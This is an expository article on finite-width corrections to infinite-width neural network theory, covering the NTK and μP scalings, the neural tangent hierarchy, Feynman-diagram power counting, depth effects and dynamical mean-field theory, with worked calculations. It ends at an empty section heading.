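# Finite-width corrections and why narrow and wide neural networks diverge late in training

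## What is the infinite-width limit, and what does it leave out?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that connect layers of simple units called neurons. Its width, N, is the number of neurons in a hidden layer, which is any layer between the input and the output. In a convolutional network, a common architecture for images, N is the number of channels in a layer. In a transformer, the architecture behind language models, N is the length of the vector that represents each piece of text. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to reduce the loss, which measures the network's error on examples.

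The infinite-width limit is the behaviour that training approaches as the width N grows with everything else fixed. Theorists study it because it is simpler than any real network. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare it to the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles but which still describes real gases. They use the name Discretization Hypothesis for a belief behind much of this work, that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations of infinite ones, much as a grid of points approximates the solution of a differential equation. Under this hypothesis, finite size mostly reduces performance in return for savings in data, memory and compute. They acknowledge that nobody has yet stated the hypothesis precisely or proved it. The hypothesis matters to anyone who trains a small model to predict what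 a larger one would do. The finite-width correction is the difference between the limit and a network with a particular N.

### A layered network and its averages

The plainest case is a fully connected network, which takes an input x of D numbers and computes

h¹ = W⁰x / √D

h^(ℓ+1) = W^ℓ φ(h^ℓ) / √N

f = (α/√N) w · φ(h^L)

Here φ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each entry, the vectors h are the preactivations of the L hidden layers, and f is the output. The entries of the matrices W and the vector w are initialized independently from a standard normal distribution. The constant α distinguishes the two kinds of limit. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) use this notation in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, where they train the same architectures at many widths.

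How similar are two inputs x and x′ inside layer ℓ? The usual measure is the feature kernel,

Φ^ℓ(x, x′) = (1/N) Σᵢ φ(hᵢ(x)) φ(hᵢ(x′)),

which is an average over the N neurons of the layer. In the first hidden layer every neuron has its own row of random weights, so the N terms are independent draws from one distribution. Their average has a mean that does not depend on N and a variance of v/N, where v is the variance of a single term. The typical deviation is therefore of order 1/√N. With v = 1 it is 0.1 at N = 100 and 0.01 at N = 10,000; halving the noise takes four times the width.

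In deeper layers, if the activations of the layer below are held fixed, each preactivation is a weighted sum of N Gaussian weights, so it is Gaussian, with a covariance equal to the feature kernel of the layer below. If that kernel has reached its limiting value, the neurons above are again independent. At finite N, they all share the same small error in the kernel, which carries through to later layers. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, extend the argument from random initialization to all of training. They track the kernels and predictions as order parameters, averaged quantities that become deterministic at infinite width, and derive fluctuations of order 1/√N around the limit, with variances of order 1/N.

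In the infinite-width limit, the distribution of neurons becomes deterministic, though each individual neuron remains random. Two very wide networks with different random initializations have different weights, but the same histogram of preactivations in each layer and the same kernels. For a network with one hidden layer, Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, write the limit as an equation for the distribution of neurons rather than for individual neurons.

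### Two ways to scale the output

The output adds up N terms with random signs, and such a sum is of order √N. Dividing by √N, with α = 1, keeps f of order 1 at the start. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, worked out how a network with this scaling trains. When gradient descent takes small steps at learning rate η, the output on an input x changes as

df(x)/dt = −η Σ K(x, x′) ℓ′(x′), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

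The sum runs over training inputs x′, ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output at x′, and the gradients are with respect to all the weights. K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a step that corrects the output on x′ also moves the output on x. In a finite network, K is random at the start and drifts as the weights move. Jacot and his co-authors proved that at infinite width it is deterministic at the start and stays constant over any training interval [0, T] on which the accumulated error signal stays bounded. The network then behaves exactly like a kernel method, which fits a function using fixed features.

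Fixed features are also what is wrong with this limit as a picture of deep learning, since networks in practice adapt their hidden layers to the data. Two lines of algebra show where the adaptation went. The output depends on one neuron through a weight of size α/√N, and the NTK is of order α², so η must equal η₀/α² if the output is to change at a rate of order 1. Hence

dhᵢ/dt ~ η · α/√N

dhᵢ/dt ~ η₀ / (α√N).

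With α = 1, the features move by order 1/√N, so their movement vanishes in the infinite-width limit. Setting α = 1/√N divides the output by N instead of √N and raises the learning rate in proportion to N, so the features move by order 1 at every width.

In the α = 1 limit, a network can learn even though each neuron's movement shrinks to zero as the width N grows. Each of the N neurons shifts by about 1/√N in a coordinated direction and reaches the output through a factor of 1/√N, so the total change in the output is about N × 1/√N × 1/√N = 1. This is called lazy training. With a 1/N output factor, the total change is N × 1 × 1/N, which is again about 1. Here each neuron changes appreciably, and this is called feature learning or rich training.

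The 1/N scaling first appeared for networks with one hidden layer, where it was called mean-field. Yang and Hu extended it to deep networks with general architectures in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) as the maximal update parameterization, or μP. The name comes from their criterion that every weight matrix should change as much as it can without making the activations or the output blow up. Their version distributes the powers of N differently so that the learning rate need not grow with width, but the training dynamics are the same for the networks here.

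The two limits also differ in the network's initial output. Under μP, it shrinks as 1/√N, so every infinitely wide network starts from f = 0 and follows the same deterministic path. In the lazy limit, the initial output remains a random Gaussian function even at infinite width, and theorists who want a deterministic path subtract it.

Bordelon and Pehlevan describe both cases with one parameter, γ. They write the output as w · φ(h^L)/(γN) and scale the learning rate by Nγ², so the features move at a rate of order γ. A constant γ gives feature learning of that strength at every width, while setting γ = 1/√N recovers the NTK scaling. A small demonstration in the paper by Simon and colleagues shows that width alone does not determine whether a network learns features. They train a network of 200 neurons to imitate a target built from three neurons. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the weights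 grow and gather around the three directions in the target. With a multiplier of 30, the weights hardly move, though the loss still falls.

### Why the parameterization comes before the comparison

Under the NTK parameterization, widening a network both shrinks its random fluctuations and lowers γ. If a narrow and a wide network differ after training, the difference may therefore have little to do with finite size itself.

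Vyas and colleagues show the effect on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained convolutional networks of depth 4 in both parameterizations, matched them to train identically at N = 128, and then varied the width. Under the NTK parameterization, wider networks trained more slowly, did worse on test images, and had kernels less aligned with the target. This fits the NTK scaling, which makes features move half as fast at N = 512 as at N = 128. Under μP, wider networks trained slightly faster, and both the test error and the kernels approached their limits at smaller N. This is one small network early in training, so the sizes of the gaps are a poor guide to other settings, but their direction is what the formula for dhᵢ/dt implies.

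Wider networks can thus do worse than narrower ones in one parameterization and better in the other, on the same data. The wrong scaling also hurts larger models. When the same group trained transformers in the standard parameterization (the default in most software, which does not adjust the learning rate for width), the chosen learning rate was too high for the widest models, and their loss stayed flat.

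Practitioners face this problem when they choose a learning rate. If the best learning rate converges to a nonzero constant as N grows, they can tune it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. Hayou (2026), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, proved that it does so under μP for deep networks without a nonlinearity. After one training step, the best rate differs from that constant by an amount of order 1/√N. Under the standard parameterization the best rate goes to zero, and under the NTK parameterization it diverges. The proof assumes that only the hidden matrices are trained, while the first and last layers keep their random initial values. Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, used a different method and reached a compatible result for deep linear networks, where the largest stable learning rate hardly varies with width under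 μP but varies strongly under the NTK scaling. Neither result covers transformers, and Hayou cites mixed reports on how well μP works for language models. μP is still the sensible choice for comparing widths, because it keeps the strength of feature learning constant as N changes.

### Parts of the target, learned at different speeds

Even in the lazy limit, where features stand still, the NTK gives a useful account of what a network learns first. Take the squared error as the loss. The kernel has eigenfunctions ψₖ, patterns over the inputs with the property that averaging K(x, x′)ψₖ(x′) over the data returns the same pattern multiplied by a number λₖ, its eigenvalue. Any target y can be written as a sum of these patterns with coefficients yₖ. If the network starts from zero, and the unit of time absorbs the learning rate, the error left in each pattern after time t is

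Δₖ(t) = yₖ e^(−λₖt).

Training learns different modes of the target at different rates. Removing 99% of the error in a mode takes about 4.6/λₖ, so a mode with an eigenvalue a hundred times smaller takes a hundred times as long. In these terms, a task is hard when much of its target lies in modes with small eigenvalues. Jacot and colleagues concluded that stopping training early keeps the modes learned quickly and leaves out the slow ones, which may be mostly noise.

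When a network's features change during training, its kernel changes too, so no fixed set of modes describes the whole of training. The kernel at each moment still determines how fast each part of the remaining error falls. Width can affect training through the kernel's eigenvalues, which set how fast each mode is learned, or through its eigenfunctions, which determine how the target divides among fast and slow modes.

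### Random starts and repeated data

A finite network's predictions depend on its random initial weights. To separate this dependence from other effects of width, researchers train an ensemble of networks of the same width from different initial weights, on the same data in the same order, and average their outputs. The spread of individual networks' predictions around this average is the initialization variance. The variance of the average itself falls as 1/E for E independent networks, so a large enough ensemble makes it negligible.

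What remains is the finite-width bias, the gap between the average of many narrow networks and the infinite-width network. For the squared error the split is exact:

expected loss of one network − loss at infinite width = initialization variance + finite-width bias.

Infinite networks cannot be trained, so experiments use the widest practical network as a stand-in. The bias arises partly because the error depends nonlinearly on the kernel, so fluctuations in the kernel do not cancel when predictions are averaged over initializations. If K is a random number, for example, the average of e^(−Kt) is larger than e^(−Kt) at the average K, because a slow kernel raises the error more than an equally likely fast one lowers it. The average kernel also shifts with width. According to the theory of Bordelon and Pehlevan, the variance and the shift in averaged predictions are both of order 1/N to leading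 order, so they can be separated with an ensemble of networks but not by measuring how the total gap shrinks with N.

Differences between widths can also depend on whether training repeats examples. In online training, the network sees each example once, so memorizing it doesn't help, and the training loss also estimates the loss on new data. In offline training, the network sees the same examples repeatedly and can drive the training loss close to zero by fitting their idiosyncrasies. A gap between two widths may then reflect different degrees of memorization, which is why Vyas and colleagues ran their main comparisons online.

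### The condition on time

All of these limits let N grow while the length of training stays the same. The theorem on the constant NTK covers a fixed interval [0, T], and Vyas and colleagues likewise say their experiments support a limit only with the training time "held fixed". To see why this condition matters, suppose a single lazy mode has eigenvalue λ at infinite width and λ − c/N at width N. The narrow network's error is then larger by a factor of e^(ct/N), which tends to 1 as N grows if t is fixed, but not if t grows in proportion to N. The absolute gap is largest around t = 1/λ, where it is roughly c/(eλN) of the mode's initial error. At a late time t, the modes that the network is just starting to learn have λ near 1/t. If c is no smaller for these modes, the gap is of order t/N, so a width that is large enough for a short run can be too small for a long one.

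Lauditi and colleagues describe the limit as holding the number of training steps, the input dimension and the batch size (the number of examples in each step) fixed as width grows, and call networks in this regime "super-wide". They find it a fair description of wide convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 but "overly optimistic" where the data are large compared with the model. An infinitely wide network can fit every example in a finite dataset perfectly, so the limit can't show how performance depends on model size when data are plentiful. Developers of large language models work in that situation because they lengthen training as they add parameters. Simon and colleagues point out that when two quantities grow together, the result can depend on their ratio, but sending width to infinity first sets the ratio of training time to width to zero.

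## How are 1/width corrections calculated when features barely move?

In the lazy limit, the untrained network's output has a Gaussian distribution over random initializations, and the NTK keeps its initial value during training. A network of finite width N departs from both, and theorists write the departures as a series in powers of 1/N. Physicists treat weakly interacting particles in much the same way, first solving the problem without interactions and then adding the interactions as small corrections. Such a series is useful only while each term is much smaller than the one before, so most of the work is finding how large each term is.

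### The first correction at initialization

Take a network with one hidden layer, the scaling α = 1 and the common nonlinearity ReLU, φ(h) = max(h, 0). Let the preactivations hᵢ and the output weights wᵢ be independent standard normal numbers. The output on a single input is

f = (1/√N) Σᵢ zᵢ, with zᵢ = wᵢ φ(hᵢ).

How far is f from Gaussian? The excess kurtosis, E[f⁴]/E[f²]² − 3, is zero for a Gaussian and positive for a distribution with heavier tails. ReLU sets half of the preactivations to zero, which halves the even moments of a normal variable, so E[φ²] = 1/2 and E[φ⁴] = 3/2. Hence

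E[z²] = 1 × 1/2 = 1/2

E[z⁴] = 3 × 3/2 = 9/2.

Written out, the fourth power of the sum has N terms in which all four indices agree and 3N(N − 1) terms in which they agree in two pairs. The other terms average to zero, which leaves

E[f⁴] = (1/N²) [N · 9/2 + 3N(N − 1) · 1/4] = 3/4 + 15/(4N).

Dividing by E[f²]² = 1/4 gives 3 + 15/N. The excess kurtosis is therefore 15/N, or 0.15 at N = 100.

The distribution of f has heavy tails because the feature kernel Φ = (1/N) Σ φ(hᵢ)² varies between initializations. For given hidden features, f is exactly Gaussian with variance Φ, so across initializations it follows a mixture of Gaussians with unequal variances, which has heavier tails than a single Gaussian. The variance of Φ divided by the square of its mean is (1/N)(3/2 − 1/4)/(1/4) = 5/N, and the excess kurtosis is three times this ratio, or 15/N.

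### Counting powers of N with diagrams

This algebra soon becomes unmanageable for deeper networks and for averages that involve gradients. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, adapted the diagrams that particle physicists use to organize similar averages. Their method finds the power of N without the full calculation.

The simplest case is a linear network with one hidden layer and the single input 1, so that f = (1/√N) Σ wᵢuᵢ. To find E[f⁴], draw four dots, one for each copy of f. The average of a product of four Gaussian weights is a sum over the three ways to pair them. Each pairing of the w's gives two lines between dots, and so does each pairing of the u's, which makes nine diagrams. In three of them, the w-lines and the u-lines join the same dots, and the diagram consists of two separate loops. In the other six, a single loop runs through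 all four dots. Each dot contributes a factor of 1/√N, from the definition of f, and each loop contributes a factor of N, from one free sum over neurons. The three two-loop diagrams are therefore worth 1 each and the six one-loop diagrams 1/N each:

E[f⁴] = 3 + 6/N.

The Gaussian value of 3 comes from the disconnected diagrams, and the finite-width correction comes from the connected ones.

Dyer and Gur-Ari also proposed a shortcut that needs no drawing. Take an average over initializations of a product of m factors, each of which is f or one of its derivatives with respect to the weights, with the derivative indices summed in pairs. Put two factors in the same cluster if they share a summed index. If nₑ clusters have an even number of factors and nₒ have an odd number, the average is at most of order N^s, with

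s = nₑ + nₒ/2 − m/2.

The mean NTK has two factors in one cluster, so s = 1 − 1 = 0 and it stays of order 1. The mean rate at which the NTK changes has four factors. Derivatives link three of them into one cluster, and the fourth, an undifferentiated f from the error signal, forms its own. Both clusters are odd, so s = 1 − 2 = −1, and the average NTK changes at a rate of order 1/N, whereas the earlier bound allowed 1/√N.

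The rule is a conjecture that has been proved for linear networks of any depth, for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth nonlinearity, and for ReLU networks when all inputs are equal. The evidence for other cases comes from simulations, in which exponents were fitted to sampled networks with three hidden layers and widths from 128 to 8,192. For one quantity with a predicted exponent of −1, the fits gave −0.98 for linear networks, −1.03 for ReLU and −1.01 for tanh. Another quantity with the same prediction fell roughly as 1/N² in linear and ReLU networks, which is consistent with the rule because it gives only an upper bound, without coefficients. *Asymptotics of Wide Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) extends the diagrams to convolutions, skip connections and pooling layers.

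Dyer and Gur-Ari expanded the kernel in powers of the training time t to get from its rate of change at the start to its movement over a whole run. They assumed that this expansion and the large-width limit can be taken in either order. The 1/N result therefore holds for any fixed t, but it doesn't cover the case where t grows with N.

### A chain of equations for the moving kernel

Write r = f − y for the error on a training example under the squared loss, and let the unit of time absorb the learning rate. By the chain rule, every quantity that depends on the weights changes at a rate set by its gradient. Applied repeatedly, this gives

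df(x₁)/dt = −Σ K(x₁, x′) r(x′)

dK(x₁, x₂)/dt = −Σ K₃(x₁, x₂, x′) r(x′)

dK₃(x₁, x₂, x₃)/dt = −Σ K₄(x₁, x₂, x₃, x′) r(x′),

and so on without end, where each new kernel is the inner product of the gradient of the previous one with ∇f. The NTK moves because of a three-input tensor, which moves because of a four-input tensor. Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, gave the chain its name, and Dyer and Gur-Ari derived the same equations at about the same time.

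The chain of equations is exact but infinite, so it has to be cut off to be useful. This is possible because the higher kernels shrink with width. Huang and Yau proved that the kernel with s inputs is at most of order N^(−(s−2)/2), apart from logarithmic factors. At initialization, K₃ is of order 1/N, smaller than the bound of N^(−1/2), because its leading part averages to zero.

The linear network with one input shows the whole structure. Its NTK is K = (1/N) Σ (wᵢ² + uᵢ²), which is close to 2. Taking gradients gives K₃ = 4f/N, K₄ = 4K/N and K₅ = 16f/N², so two equations describe all of training:

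df/dt = −K(f − y)

dK/dt = −(4/N) f(f − y).

Along any solution, K² − 4f²/N stays constant. If the network starts at f = 0 with K = 2 and learns the target y, its kernel ends at

K = 2√(1 + y²/N) ≈ 2 + y²/N.

For y = 1 and N = 100, the kernel moves from 2 to about 2.01.

### Where to cut the chain

For an answer accurate to order 1/N, Dyer and Gur-Ari kept K₄ at its initial value and dropped K₅ and everything above it. Their rule puts the average rate of change of K₄ at order 1/N², so its movement affects only the next term in the series. With K₄ constant, they could integrate the equations back down the chain. The kernel's movement is

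K(t) − K(0) = −∫ K₃ r + ∫∫ K₄ r r,

where K₃ and K₄ have their initial values, the integrals run over past training time, and r is the error that a constant kernel would leave. A second integral gives the change in the output. At each earlier moment, the shift in the kernel slightly changes how fast the error falls, and later training then damps that change at the usual exponential rate. They compared these formulas with real training on two classes of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ten images per class. The predicted curves followed individual networks closely. It was a small and easy problem, and one on which the infinite-width formula would already do fairly well.

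Huang and Yau showed that the hierarchy can be cut at any level p by holding the p-input kernel constant, and they bounded the resulting error. Their theorem requires a smooth nonlinearity with bounded derivatives, which excludes ReLU but allows smooth approximations to it. It also requires infinitesimal training steps and inputs of similar size, any few of which are linearly independent. Up to factors that depend on the data, the error in the outputs is of order (t/√N)^p times at most one further power of t. Keeping more levels therefore helps only while t is well below √N. The theorem holds only up to a time of about √(λN/M), where M is the number of training examples and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the initial NTK on them.

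For the theorem to cover training to the end, the width N must be much larger than M^(7/2) if the equations are truncated at p = 2, which amounts to freezing the NTK, and much larger than M³ if they are truncated at p = 3. With a thousand examples, M³ is a billion neurons per layer, ignoring the constants and λ. At the widths people use, the theorem covers only the early part of training. The truncated equations may stay accurate for longer, since the theorem gives only an upper bound on their error.

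In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), Roberts, Yaida and Hanin cut the chain at the same order but treat the starting values differently. Dyer and Gur-Ari's formula uses the initial kernel of the particular network. Naveh, Ben David and colleagues noted in *Predicting the Outputs of Finite Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Gradients* (2020) that the kernel's random variation then has to be measured. Their own series applies to networks trained with noise until they reach equilibrium, as in Bayesian inference. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin instead calculate the joint statistics of the outputs and kernels over initializations, layer by layer. Besides the NTK, they use two kinds of tensor, the dNTK and the ddNTK. The dNTK combines one second derivative of the output with two gradients and governs the first change in the NTK. The ddNTK contains either a third derivative or two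 second derivatives and governs the change in the dNTK. At order 1/N, they treat the ddNTK as constant and neglect everything with more derivatives. This assumes that the weights stay close enough to their initial values for a third-order expansion to describe the output.

The first correction has two main parts, the randomness of the initial kernel and the kernel's movement during training. In the linear example, the standard deviation of K over initializations is 2/√N, which is 0.2 at N = 100, while K moved by only 0.01 during training. So for a single network, nearly all of the difference from the limiting kernel exists before training begins. Averaging over many networks makes the two parts comparable, because the remaining effect of the initial randomness is proportional to the kernel's variance, 4/N, which is of the same order as the movement.

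The kernel shifts in response to the targets, which is a small amount of feature learning. Huang and Yau thought this shift was the likely reason that convolutional networks outperformed their infinite-width kernels by 5–6% in earlier experiments. Their theorem doesn't cover accuracy on new data, so that explanation remains a guess. It would fit Vyas and colleagues' finding that widening a network under the NTK parameterization made it worse on CIFAR-10 test images.

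### From powers of N to actual numbers

Counting powers of N shows that a correction is of order 1/N but doesn't show whether its coefficient is 0.1 or 100. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (Guillen, Misof and Gerken, 2025) introduces diagrams that also give the coefficients. Earlier diagrams that gave coefficients covered only preactivations, which describe a network before training. The new ones include the NTK, the dNTK and the ddNTK, which are needed to calculate the first correction to training. In the summary for the 2026 ICML conference, Guillen and colleagues say the diagrams shorten derivations from several pages to a few lines.

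The basic quantities in this calculation are cumulants, which are averages of products minus the parts that simpler averages already explain. One of them, F, measures how the NTK's fluctuations correlate with the preactivations. F at each layer is the sum of two diagrams. In the first, both signals pass through the same neuron in the layer below, which creates a new correlation of order 1/N. In the second, they pass through two different neurons whose existing correlation is measured by F at that layer. Each layer therefore adds a new correction to the one carried over from the layer below.

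Guillen and colleagues solved these recursions numerically for fully connected networks with GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and compared the results with averages over up to a million random networks. At the fourth layer, the mean kernels with their 1/N correction closely matched the sampled averages at widths of about 20 and above. They also proved that for ReLU, and for any other nonlinearity that scales with its input, the mean NTK of an input with itself has no finite-width correction. The mean for two different inputs does have one, and so does the variance in both cases. All of these comparisons concern untrained networks, so they don't show that the same series predicts a trained network of width 20.

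### Depth multiplies the corrections

The earlier calculation for ReLU shows how depth enters. Suppose each layer's weights carry an extra factor of √2, the usual choice for ReLU, so that the feature kernel of an input with itself keeps the same mean from layer to layer. Given its value Φ in one layer, the preactivations in the next are independent Gaussians, and the new value is

Φ × (2/N) Σᵢ φ(gᵢ)²,

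where the gᵢ are standard normal numbers. The multiplier has mean 1 and variance 5/N, the same 5/N as before. The layers multiply independent factors of this kind, so after L layers

E[Φ²]/E[Φ]² = (1 + 5/N)^L ≈ e^(5L/N), taking the input's kernel as fixed.

A network with 10 layers of 100 neurons and one with 100 layers of 1,000 neurons both give about 1.6, which means the standard deviation is about 80% of the mean. With 10 layers of 1,000 neurons, the standard deviation is about 23% of the mean. Increasing the width tenfold therefore doesn't reduce the relative standard deviation if the depth also grows tenfold.

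*Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Hanin and Nica, 2019) proved the corresponding result for the NTK of a fully connected ReLU network. The same ratio of moments for the NTK lies between two constant multiples of e^(5L/N), so if depth and width grow together, the kernel stays random even in an infinitely large network. When layers have different widths, the sum of 1/N over the layers replaces L/N, so one layer of 20 neurons adds as much to the sum as fifty layers of 1,000.

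Depth also increases the kernel's movement. For a first gradient step on a single example, Hanin and Nica found that the average change in the NTK, relative to its mean, is of order

(L²/(N·D)) e^(5L/N),

where D is the number of input coordinates. At fixed depth this falls as 1/N, in agreement with the diagrams. If L, N and D all grow in proportion, a single step changes the kernel by an amount comparable to the kernel itself. They concluded that one can replace the expansion in 1/N by one in L/N. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin likewise use the depth-to-width ratio to judge the size of the finite-width terms in a trained network's predictions.

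Hanin and Nica conjectured that, for some small but nonzero values of L/N, networks are stable enough to train and flexible enough to learn some features from the data. Larger values are of little practical use in this architecture because gradients become numerically unstable. The theorems cover only the initial kernel and its change in the first training step, and the exponent of 5 is specific to ReLU.

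### Reusing one matrix, or scaling each layer down

The ratio L/N depends on two features of these networks: every layer has its own random matrix, and every layer replaces the signal from the one below. Recurrent networks lack the first feature. They process a sequence by applying the same matrix W at every step, so an error that W makes once, it makes again. Seleznova (2026), in *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?*, found an exact formula for the linear case, where the hidden vector after k steps is W^k times the input. The entries of W are random complex Gaussians of variance 1/N, which at infinite width keeps the average squared length of the vector constant. At finite N, relative to its starting value, that average is

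Q = N/((k + 1)(k + 2)) × [Π(1 + j/N) − Π(1 − j/N)],

where both products run over j from 0 to k + 1. When N is large and k is comparable to √N, this is close to sinh(u)/u with u = k²/(2N). The corrections are thus governed by k²/N instead of L/N. For N = 10,000, the formula gives 1.04 after 100 steps, 1.8 after 200 and about 10 after 300. With a fresh matrix at each step, the average would stay at exactly 1, and even its fluctuations would need a number of steps of order N to become large.

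The reason is that repeated multiplication by one matrix keeps strengthening the directions it amplifies, while independent matrices amplify different directions. The infinite-width theory doesn't capture this difference, since it gives the same signal sizes for both architectures. Seleznova proved that the growth is at least as large with real Gaussian weights, and in simulations the signals in recurrent ReLU networks grew even faster. These results are for random initial weights, and training could reduce or increase the growth. Linear recurrences are a building block of some current models for long sequences, where k may well exceed √N.

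In a residual network, each layer adds to the signal instead of replacing it. In the linear version, Y_ℓ = Y_(ℓ−1) + W_ℓ Y_(ℓ−1)/√L. The factor 1/√L makes each layer's contribution to the relative variance of the kernel of order 1/(LN), so the total over L layers is of order 1/N and does not grow with depth.

Zhang and Hayou (2026), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks*, proved that this good behaviour survives training. They used μP, trained only the residual matrices, and stated the result for one training example. After any fixed number T of gradient steps, the root-mean-square distance between the network's output and its deterministic limit is at most

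C_T (1/√N + 1/√L).

Width and depth enter as a sum, so the two limits commute, meaning that the result is the same whether width grows first, depth grows first, or both grow at a fixed ratio. The proof needs gradient clipping, a common safeguard that caps the size of each update. Without it, the output of a typical network still converges, but at any fixed width the mean square of the output after one step goes to infinity as L grows, because the first update can be arbitrarily large. The constant C_T does not depend on N or L but may depend on T, so the theorem does not cover training runs that lengthen as the network grows.

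### Why the series fails under strong feature learning

These calculations of training assume the lazy scaling, which makes the higher kernels small, except for the residual result, which uses μP. If γ, the strength of feature learning, can take any value, each additional level of the hierarchy gains a factor of γ√N, and the bound on the kernel with s inputs changes from N^(−(s−2)/2) to γ^(s−2). The two bounds agree in the lazy case, where γ = 1/√N. If γ stays constant as N grows, none of the higher kernels vanish at infinite width, so large N doesn't justify truncating the hierarchy at any level.

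The linear example shows what goes wrong. With constant γ, the kernel of an infinitely wide network that starts at f = 0 ends training at

K = 2√(1 + γ²y²) = 2 + γ²y² − γ⁴y⁴/4 + …

The series converges only if γ|y| is at most 1. At γy = 0.3, the series through its first correction gives 2.09, close to the exact value of 2.088. At γy = 2, the exact value is 4.47, but the partial sums are 6, then 2, then 10, and adding more terms increases the error. K itself grows smoothly with γ, so the divergence comes from expanding around a kernel that never moves, not from a singularity in the network.

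A wider network doesn't help either, because the formula no longer depends on N. The lazy series combines feature learning and finite width into one small effect, which is correct only when γ shrinks as 1/√N. When γ stays constant, a series in 1/N has to start from an infinite-width limit in which the features already move. Dynamical mean-field theory calculates the fluctuations around that limit.

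## What does dynamical mean-field theory add when the network learns features?

Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) first solves the infinite-width limit with feature learning at full strength, then treats finite width as a small perturbation of that solution. Bordelon and Pehlevan worked out the infinite-width equations in 2022 and the finite-width corrections in 2023.

### One neuron and an average

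Take a network with one hidden layer and a single training example with target y. Let Δ = y − f be the error, h the preactivation of a neuron and z its output weight. Under the squared loss, with small steps and an input of standard length, each neuron follows

dh/dt = γ Δ φ′(h) z

dz/dt = γ Δ φ(h),

where φ′ is the slope of the nonlinearity. The other neurons enter these equations only through Δ, since the output is an average over all of them, f = ⟨z φ(h)⟩/γ. At infinite width this average is deterministic, so it is enough to follow one typical neuron with a random start, which Huang and Deng call the "representative" neuron. In practice one guesses the course of Δ over training, simulates many random neurons that receive this error signal, averages them to get a new Δ, and repeats until the guess and the average agree. Nobody has to build a large network to do this.

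For a linear network the equations have a solution in closed form. Let G be the integral of Δ over the training time so far. The sum h + z grows by a factor of e^(γG), and the difference h − z shrinks by the same factor. Averaging over the random starts gives

γf = sinh(2γG)

K = 2 cosh(2γG) = 2√(1 + γ²f²).

At the end of training, f = y and K is the kernel whose series in γ diverged in the lazy expansion. For example, when γy = 2, h + z has by then grown by a factor of 2.06.

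Deeper networks are harder because the same random matrix carries features forward and gradients backward, so a neuron's earlier activity affects it later in training through its neighbours. The equations must therefore include feature kernels Φ(t, s) that compare two different times, and response functions that measure how strongly a past signal returns. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) faced the same difficulty in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, which extends the theory to a network that trains on one task and then on another. With one hidden layer, the first task influences the second only through the values of h and z at the switch, but with more layers, the whole history of the first task enters the equations for the second.

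### A probability for the averages

At finite width the averages are random. Collect all of them (the kernels, the predictions and the errors, at every time) into one long list of order parameters q. Neurons in a layer influence each other only through q, so the probability of a particular q over random initializations is built from N similar factors, one per neuron:

p(q) ∝ exp(N · S(q)).

Physicists call S the action. It is a log-probability per neuron and does not itself depend on N.

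A single average shows how this works. Let q be the mean of N squared standard normal numbers, which is the feature kernel of a linear layer for one input. Its probability density is proportional to q^(N/2 − 1) e^(−Nq/2), so

S(q) = ½ (ln q − q),

apart from a factor of 1/q that doesn't grow with N. S has its peak at q = 1. Moving from there to q = 0.5 multiplies the exponential by about e^(−10) when N = 100 and by e^(−97) when N = 1,000. Near the peak, S falls off as −(q − 1)²/4, so the exponential is close to a Gaussian with variance 2/N, which is indeed the variance of an average of N squared normals.

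The full theory follows the same pattern with many variables. The infinite-width limit is the peak of S, and the conditions for a peak are the DMFT equations. The curvature of S at the peak gives the leading covariance of the order parameters, Σ/N, where Σ, which physicists call the propagator, is minus the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives. If S is lopsided around its peak, as measured by its third derivatives, the average of q also shifts from its limit by an amount of order 1/N. Higher derivatives contribute further powers of 1/N.

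The feature-learning strength γ enters S through the single-neuron equations, which the calculation keeps in full. The theory is therefore perturbative in 1/N but not in γ, unlike the truncated hierarchy of kernels. A wide network can learn features strongly and still be close to its infinite-width limit.

### Fresh noise and how it travels

Bordelon and Pehlevan write the covariance of the measurable quantities as

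Σ = D⁻¹ κ (D⁻¹)ᵀ.

The matrix κ contains the fresh noise. Its entry for a feature kernel is the variance of one neuron's contribution, ⟨φ(h)⁴⟩ − ⟨φ(h)²⟩², which is 5/4 for a ReLU neuron with a standard normal preactivation. Dividing the entry by N gives the variance the kernel would have if every neuron received the exact infinite-width signals from the rest of the network.

In a real finite network those signals are slightly wrong too, and D accounts for this. Write D = 1 − M, where M lists how much a small change in one order parameter changes another directly. Then

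D⁻¹ = 1 + M + M² + …

The 1 stands for noise where it first arises, M for noise that has passed along one link, M² for noise that has passed along two, and so on. Some links run from one layer to the next, and others run forward in time.

The untrained ReLU network with rescaled weights provides a simple check of the propagator. Each layer adds a relative variance of 5/N to the feature kernel and passes on the deviation from the layer below unchanged, so the propagator gives a relative variance of 5L/N after L layers. The exact value is (1 + 5/N)^L − 1. For 10 layers of 100 neurons, the propagator gives 0.50 and the exact formula gives 0.63. The difference is of order (L/N)², which a leading-order theory leaves out.

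During training, a deviation in the NTK changes how fast the error falls, the error drives the features, and the features determine the NTK at later times. Earlier DMFT calculations, including Bordelon and Pehlevan's own, left the errors out of q because the kernels determine them completely at infinite width. At finite width, this omits the feedback through the errors and gives the wrong variance whenever the features change, so Bordelon and Pehlevan added the errors and the NTK to the action.

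### One lazy mode in numbers

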